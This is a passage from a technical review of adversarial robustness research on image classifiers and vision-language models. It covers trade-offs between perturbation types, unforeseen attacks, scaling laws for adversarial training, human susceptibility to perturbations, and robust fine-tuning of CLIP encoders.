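More varied training avoided most of these losses. AutoAugment, the last column of the table, is a learned mixture of image transformations, tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the test. AutoAugment still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. However, the heat map for the network trained this way showed that it was more fragile than an ordinary network at some frequencies.

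They also trained networks on nearly all the corruptions and tested each network on one left out of its training. Accuracy on impulse noise was 90.2%, far above the 54.3% from ordinary training, but the training set included two similar patterns, shot noise and speckle noise. Accuracy on fog was 90.6%, barely above the 90.0% from ordinary training. That training set excluded snow, the other weather effect that hides part of the scene, for technical reasons. These results fit the idea that resistance spreads mainly between similar patterns.

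### From one norm to another

Similar trade-offs arise between resistance to different kinds of perturbations computed to cause errors. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared ℓ∞ budgets with ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|. An ℓ1 budget allows large changes to a few values, while an ℓ∞ budget allows only small changes to any value but lets all of them change.

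"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" proves, using the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, that a network sometimes cannot resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each input by up to 0.06 can reverse the average of the 10,000 faint inputs but not the one reliable input. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can reverse the reliable input but can move the average of the faint ones, typically 0.03 in size, by only 0.0002.

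The ℓ1 attacker can take an example of class +1 and change its reliable input to −1. The ℓ∞ attacker can take an example of class −1 whose reliable input is correct and make its faint inputs look like class +1. The two results are indistinguishable, so any classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. Tramèr and Boneh showed that a classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They proved a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

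Real images are less extreme. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks on two types of perturbation at once, either averaging the losses or using only the worse perturbation for each image. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, and the ℓ1 budget was 2000/255, enough to move seven values across the whole brightness range. The table gives accuracy when the attacker may choose the more harmful type for each image:

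| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 noise | ℓ∞ noise or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average loss | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, worse perturbation | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both types helped greatly, but it did not match separate training. Networks trained on one type reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ noise and 66.2% under ℓ1 noise, so a network without a trade-off could have scored up to 66.2% in the first column. The networks trained on both types classified all their perturbed training images correctly, which suggests that they had memorised part of the task. Training also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

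An attacker can also combine types of perturbation. When Tramèr and Boneh added weaker ℓ∞ noise to a smaller rotation and shift, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of combination cut accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

MNIST results also show that training on several types of perturbation can make a network seem more robust than it is. A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations was only about 50% accurate under the strongest tests. It had learned to ignore pixels below a certain brightness, which protects against small ℓ∞ changes. An attacker limited by ℓ1 or ℓ2 size can still push a single pixel over that threshold, but PGD misses these perturbations because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Attacks that don't use gradients found them.

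More recent networks still have this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the norms than in ℓ∞ tests alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. The ℓ∞-trained models it examined in detail were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

### Unforeseen attacks

A defender cannot list every pattern in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG code, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The last three are procedural patterns. The fog comes from an algorithm that draws artificial clouds, and Gabor noise is made of many small striped patches. The attacker uses gradients to adjust settings such as the direction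 of the snow or the angle of the stripes. Random versions of these patterns had little effect on the networks.

Accuracy under different attacks is hard to compare, so Kang and colleagues score each network relative to networks trained on the attack in question:

score = 100 · Σ (network's accuracy at size εₖ) / Σ (best accuracy from training on that attack, at size εₖ)

Both sums run over six perturbation sizes. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the results below, the last column averages the scores on the six benchmark attacks:

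| Training (budgets in brightness steps) | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ budget 16 and ℓ2 budget 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training with a small ℓ∞ budget tripled the average score on unforeseen attacks, meaning those not used in training. Larger budgets kept improving the score on ℓ∞ attacks for a while but lowered the score on unforeseen ones, which suggests that the networks were specialising in ℓ∞ noise. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 attacks alone and raised the best score on unforeseen attacks by only 0.2.

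Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. But the rise from 14.0 to 50.7 is substantial, and it is hard to explain if networks learn to resist only the patterns they were trained on. Still, 50.7 is far below the scores of networks tested on the attack they were trained on, which were above 80 and often above 90.

The ℓ2-trained networks improved substantially on Gabor noise, snow and elastic warping, which look nothing like ℓ2 noise, but not on fog. Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training fails to protect against fog, although they used a different dataset and did not adjust the fog to cause errors.

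Training without adversarial perturbations helped less. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image, raised a ResNet-50's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its score on Gabor noise from 4.9 to 11.1. Training on repainted pictures, which discourages reliance on texture, raised the average only to 14.6. Neither method raised the score on the JPEG attack above its original 1.8.

The size of the test perturbation also affects whether resistance appears to carry over. A network trained on ℓ2 perturbations resisted slight elastic warping well but failed under stronger warping, so a test using only slight warping would have missed the failure. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also reports that training on elastic warping transfers poorly to other attacks and sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to them.

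Training can improve transfer without using the new attack. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) adds a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the variation in a network's internal features between perturbations of the same image. This improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. However, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) found in *Frame the adversary* that adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable to perturbations with structure in a transform domain. They limited perturbation size differently from usual, so their result is better evidence that a weakness remains than of how severe it is compared with ordinary attacks.

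### Universal patterns

Some patterns can disrupt a network without being tailored to each image. Yin and colleagues found single waves that reduced an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to less than 10% when added to the test images, although people could still recognise the objects. These waves changed each colour value by about 27 brightness steps on average. At about 18 steps, the most damaging waves still reduced accuracy to below 30%. Training on Gaussian noise protected the network against the higher-frequency waves but made it more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

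Universal adversarial training targets such patterns directly. It looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss over the whole dataset, and trains the network to withstand it:

minimise over θ: max over δ in S of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Ordinary adversarial training finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss on each image separately, then averages those losses. Universal adversarial training uses one perturbation shared by all images. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the shared perturbation, so this version can avoid repeated inner steps for every image.

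Resisting one perturbation shared by all images is also a weaker requirement than resisting perturbations chosen separately for each image. Within the same budget, the worst average loss from a shared perturbation cannot exceed the average of the worst losses for each image. A network with a low adversarial loss at some budget therefore has a low average loss under every universal pattern within that budget. This guarantee does not extend to larger patterns, such as the waves in the heat maps, or to changes whose size the norm measures poorly, such as fog.

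Resistance to universal perturbations is weak evidence of resistance to perturbations made for each image. In the toy problem, an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each example can almost always fool the classifier that averages the faint inputs. A universal perturbation has to push every example the same way. Subtracting 0.06 from all the faint inputs makes the classifier misclassify class +1 but moves class −1 further from the boundary, so accuracy falls only to about 50%.

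### Separate pathways for different attacks

If one set of weights can't resist every attack, a network could use different weights for different attacks. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, June 2026) took this approach for pixel noise and colour changes. Noise perturbations tend to have more high-frequency energy, while colour changes are mostly low-frequency because they affect large areas evenly.

Robustness to small ℓ2 perturbations conflicts with ignoring colour changes. An attacker who changes the input by a small ℓ2 distance ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of its gradient g, so a robust network needs a short gradient. But the network must also respond to some useful direction u, which requires g·u to be at least some value C, so g must have length at least C/‖u‖. If the network must ignore colour changes as well, g has to be perpendicular to all colour directions, and its minimum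 length becomes C divided by the distance from u to the subspace those directions span. If u makes an angle of 30 degrees with that subspace, the minimum length doubles.

TaFD groups the known attacks by their frequency statistics and trains a small classifier to guess which group an image belongs to. At several points in the network, the image's signals then pass through a frequency filter and a set of weights reserved for that group. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues compared it with two existing methods for training on several attacks:

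| Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ noise, 8/255 | ACE colour attack | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD balances the attacks better, but its network still misclassifies 86% of images under ℓ∞ noise, so it is not robust to that noise. TaFD also loses its advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, where it averaged 12.2% with the same ResNet-34 design, compared with 14.1% for MNG.

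Much of the improvement seems to come from using separate weights rather than from frequency filtering. Average accuracy was 26.0% when every image used the same pathway, 29.4% with separate weights but no frequency filtering, and 31.9% with both. Attacks that also targeted the small classifier often misled it, but they did not reduce accuracy further. These tests used only attack types that TaFD had trained on, so they did not measure whether it would resist a new one.

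### Evidence of general resistance

To show that a network ignores artificial patterning in general, researchers would have to leave whole families of patterns out of training. Leaving out impulse noise is a weak test if the network has trained on shot and speckle noise. A stronger test would exclude all random pixel noise, or all procedural textures, and then test several members of the missing family. Repeated use also makes a benchmark less reliable, because researchers start to choose methods that do well on it. The final test should therefore include patterns that nobody used to develop the method.

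The evaluation must also search for the worst member of each family, since random fog or snow can be harmless even when a version adjusted to fool the network is not. That search should attack the finished network with full knowledge of the defence, cover a wide range of sizes, and include attacks that don't use gradients, to catch failures like the one on MNIST. The evaluation should also test combinations, such as noise with a slight rotation. It should report accuracy under the worst pattern for each family separately, because an average across families can hide a complete failure on one of them.

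Finally, the network must still recognise real textures. A network could resist stripes and speckles by ignoring all fine patterns, a form of the excessive invariance that some robust MNIST networks showed. Clean accuracy might not reveal this, because a network can identify many objects by shape alone. A better check would use photographs of things identified mainly by texture, such as types of cloth, tree bark or animal fur, and require the trained network to match an ordinary network's accuracy.

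## Whether scale would bring human-level robustness

Robust accuracy has risen since 2017 largely because researchers used larger networks, more training images and more computation. Optimists can therefore expect enough of all three to make networks as robust as people. Others think that existing methods improve too slowly to reach that level and that the field needs a different one. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argued for the second view after finding that the robustness of adversarially trained networks did not grow in proportion to their size. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network leads RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, ran the most thorough test of the question. They measured how robustness grows with network size, data and computation, then extrapolated the trend.

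### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. Each run used 5 million to 100 million generated images, nearly all of them only once.

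They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs, and a value of 0 means that the measure finds no difference. Their image sets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Their main formula is equivalent to

L = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^κ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the fit determines the other constants. L is the TRADES loss on test images, which reflects both clean and robust accuracy. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third term is constant, so the loss can't fall below it however large the network and dataset become.

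Poor images raise the floor as well as the second term. In the fit, the floor is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, so a better generator would help even if the supply of images were unlimited. The formula also accurately predicted the loss for two image sets left out of the fit.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times as much computation should go to a network about 10 times as large, trained on about 10 times as many images. By this standard, the network behind the earlier record of 70.69% was too large for the amount of training it received. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training computation. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59%. Their largest run set the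 current record of 73.71%.

### The cost of reaching human level

According to the fitted law, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans perform at about the same level, and that reaching it with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. A cluster of 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors, among the fastest available in 2024, would need about 3,000 years.

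The number of years is much less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish. The estimate extends the trend to hundreds of millions of times more computation than anyone has used on the problem. It also depends heavily on the floor, because the computation needed for each further improvement rises steeply as the loss approaches it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted another formula that handles poor images better, and its floor for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48. A loss of 0.50 would therefore be impossible under that formula, though the first allows it with a great deal of computation.

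Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with one loss on one dataset. The formulas for a more efficient method would have different constants, and the method might need much less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore recommend work on training algorithms and network designs, and do not conclude that human-level robustness is out of reach.

### Perturbed images that no longer show their original class

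A ceiling of 90% seems odd, because the usual perturbation budgets are supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. To test this, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong. On average, they gave the original label for about 64% of these images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unperturbed versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

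The researchers also asked GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, to label the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer showed their original class. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

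The network's robustness helps to explain this. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint signals, so an attacker has to change features that people also use, for example by blending part of an animal into the background. CIFAR-10 images have so few pixels that changing each by eight brightness steps can sometimes be enough to do this. Attacks on more robust networks may therefore produce more invalid images.

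To reach 100% robust accuracy, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for a picture in which people now see a different animal. That would be a form of the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust MNIST networks.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so invalid images explain why the ceiling is below 100% but not why networks do worse than people.

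The human estimate is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and their answers determined both the human score and which images to exclude. The attack targeted the network, so the study measured how often people could still see the original class, not how well they would withstand an attack designed for them. The predicted ceiling and the human score come from very different measurements, so their close match may be partly a coincidence.

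### Results since 2024

The forecast of slow progress has held so far on CIFAR-10. The largest later gain comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared in 2025. They trained vision transformers on 50 million generated images and varied the size of the network and the length of training. A pass here means 50,000 images:

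| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network trains at about a third of the speed, so the last result took about 16 times as long as the first on the same hardware. Four doublings of computation therefore added 3.7 points, or about 0.9 points each. If every further doubling added as much, reaching 90% would take about 17 more, or 130,000 times as much computation. This estimate is far lower than the forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues implies, but it is optimistic because gains usually shrink near a ceiling.

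*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported the higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, which fell to 73.10% under a better attack. The method replaces any internal signal close to its average value with that average, and takes almost no extra computation to add to a trained network. It also raised AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by about two points, but those gains should be tested against the better attack too.

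The slow progress only weakly supports the forecast, because few people have tried to beat the record. All 98 robust models that Bunzel counted on the main CIFAR-10 list in 2026 date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody has published a CIFAR-10 run with thousands of times more computation, which would test the scaling law directly.

The gap also depends on the perturbation budget. The best vision transformer in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reaches 72.03% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 91.74% at 2/255. Networks may therefore be close to human level for the smallest perturbations, though they remain far below it at the standard budget.

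The best evidence that scale would bring human-level robustness comes from ImageNet. The vision transformer of Wang, Li and colleagues used about 12 times the training computation of the previous best model and scored more than 11 points above the leader on RobustBench. That gain is much larger than the one on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the ImageNet model trained on varied new photographs from the web, while the CIFAR-10 models trained on images from generators that had learned from CIFAR-10 itself. But a single result cannot show where the trend would level off.

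Scale also helps with distortions that nobody computes to fool a particular network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the average success rate of six kinds of image change, including random perturbations, geometric masks and ordinary corruptions:

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of weights)

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the success rate by about 13 points. But none of these changes is a worst-case perturbation, so the trend is weak evidence about adversarial robustness.

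### People's responses to briefly shown images

Perturbations computed on networks can affect people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made the task hard enough to reveal small effects. They computed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates blurred peripheral vision. The perturbation budget was 32/255, at which people could notice the pattern but still recognise the object when they had time.

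The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two networks that were not used to make the perturbations, the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted one changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

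People also made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with inverted ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect.

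In another condition, participants saw an object from neither class, such as an aeroplane, with a slightly stronger perturbation towards "cat" or "dog", and had to choose one of the two. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may use the extra time to correct its first impression through feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack. If so, adding such connections to networks might make them more robust. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations, but perturbations computed on networks without feedback may not transfer to a brain that has time to use feedback.

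### Small perturbations viewed at length

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and gave participants no time limit. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people saw two slightly different versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might be asked which version of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself could not determine the answer.

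| The two versions | How often people chose as the networks predicted, all budgets (95% interval) | Cohen's d at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| More and less like the picture's own class | 53% to 55% | 0.18 |
| Perturbed towards another class, and the same pattern flipped left to right | 55% to 57% | 0.20 |
| Perturbed towards two different classes | 55% to 57% | 0.18 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the effects are small, but they are reliable. In the last experiment, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at 2/255. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. The comparison is fair because the perturbations had to transfer to both the network and the people.

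People made few errors when naming the object in a single picture, even with perturbations of 16/255. The perturbations therefore bias close comparisons without changing what people think they see. The shared bias fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations often contain real information about the target class. Networks respond to that information far more strongly than people do.

An experiment's design can also produce agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could often predict the labels that networks give to images such as television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people were making educated guesses, helped by superficial features such as colour and by the limited choice of answers. When they controlled for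 these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Their criticism applies less to Veerabadran's last experiment, where participants answered opposite questions about the same pairs of pictures.

Nobody knows how robust people would be to a worst-case attack, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to an image. All these experiments used perturbations computed on networks, and an ordinary network can also look robust when it is tested only with attacks that transfer badly to it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guo, Lee and colleagues that found neurons in primates susceptible to adversarial perturbations. People clearly outperform networks under the attacks that researchers can run, but researchers have no exact target for "human-level robustness".

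### Broad pretraining and robust fine-tuning

Ordinary pretraining has not brought large models closer to human robustness, even though they learn from far more varied images than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifiers do. CLIP confidently matches slightly altered noise with captions, and small perturbations changed nearly all of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers. CLIP's weakness matters beyond classification because many vision-language models use its image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers for the language model to process.

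Adversarial training of such a model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so most researchers briefly fine-tune the encoder instead. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) identifies TeCoA (2023) as the first such method. TeCoA perturbs ImageNet images and trains the encoder to match them with captions that name the correct class. The aim is "zero-shot" robustness, or resistance to perturbations on new classification tasks without further training.

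Training on one set of class names can damage the general knowledge that makes CLIP useful. *Robust CLIP* (2024) therefore introduced FARE, which needs no labels. It minimises

E[ max over allowed δ of ‖F(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖₂² ]

where F is the encoder in training and F₀ is a frozen copy of the original. This is an invariance objective with a fixed target. The encoder cannot satisfy it by giving every picture the same output, because F₀ gives different pictures different outputs. Since F stays close to F₀ on ordinary pictures, a language model trained with the original encoder can use the new one without retraining. The researchers placed the new encoder in LLaVA, a vision-language model, and it withstood an attack that had controlled the output of the original version.

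Recent work keeps this plan but changes what guides the encoder:

- *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions instead of class names, so that the encoder learns from more of the picture's content.
- *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* computes perturbations against richer descriptions, so that they don't depend on one particular wording. It reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy on new tasks.
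- *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes the encoder once, then tests it inside LLaVA on classification, captioning and questions about images.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) criticizes many of these methods for fine-tuning on a labelled classification dataset much narrower than CLIP's original training data. It also describes two alternatives to changing the encoder. One learns text prompts that match perturbed images with the right captions, and the other defends the model only when it is in use.

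Results on ImageNet suggest that ordinary pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning has limits. Huang, Chen and Lin started from DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. After adversarial training without generated images, a ConvNeXt-B had a clean accuracy of 71.91% and a robust accuracy of 49.40% at 4/255, and a vision transformer had 73.75% and 51.62%. The best network on RobustBench of similar size to the ConvNeXt-B has a robust accuracy of 56.16%. Differences in the length of training may explain part of this gap, but broad pretraining did not close it.

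Applying adversarial training during pretraining appears to work better. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type model from scratch on perturbed web images. They then used it to build a version of LLaVA, continuing adversarial training while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions about images. They report that the CLIP-type model's robustness on ImageNet exceeded that of the best earlier models of its kind by about 20%. The LLaVA version improved robustness by about 30% for captioning and 20% for questions about images. Both models also recognised unperturbed images from new tasks better than the baselines. This is evidence that scale can improve performance on both clean and perturbed images, at least when training includes perturbations throughout.

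Another way to scale is to use more computation when a model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on vision-language models under strong image attacks, adding computation by, for example, lengthening the prompt. Extra computation that improved answers on clean images did not necessarily improve them on perturbed ones. It could make a model much more robust, but only if training had prepared the model to apply its instructions to perturbed images.
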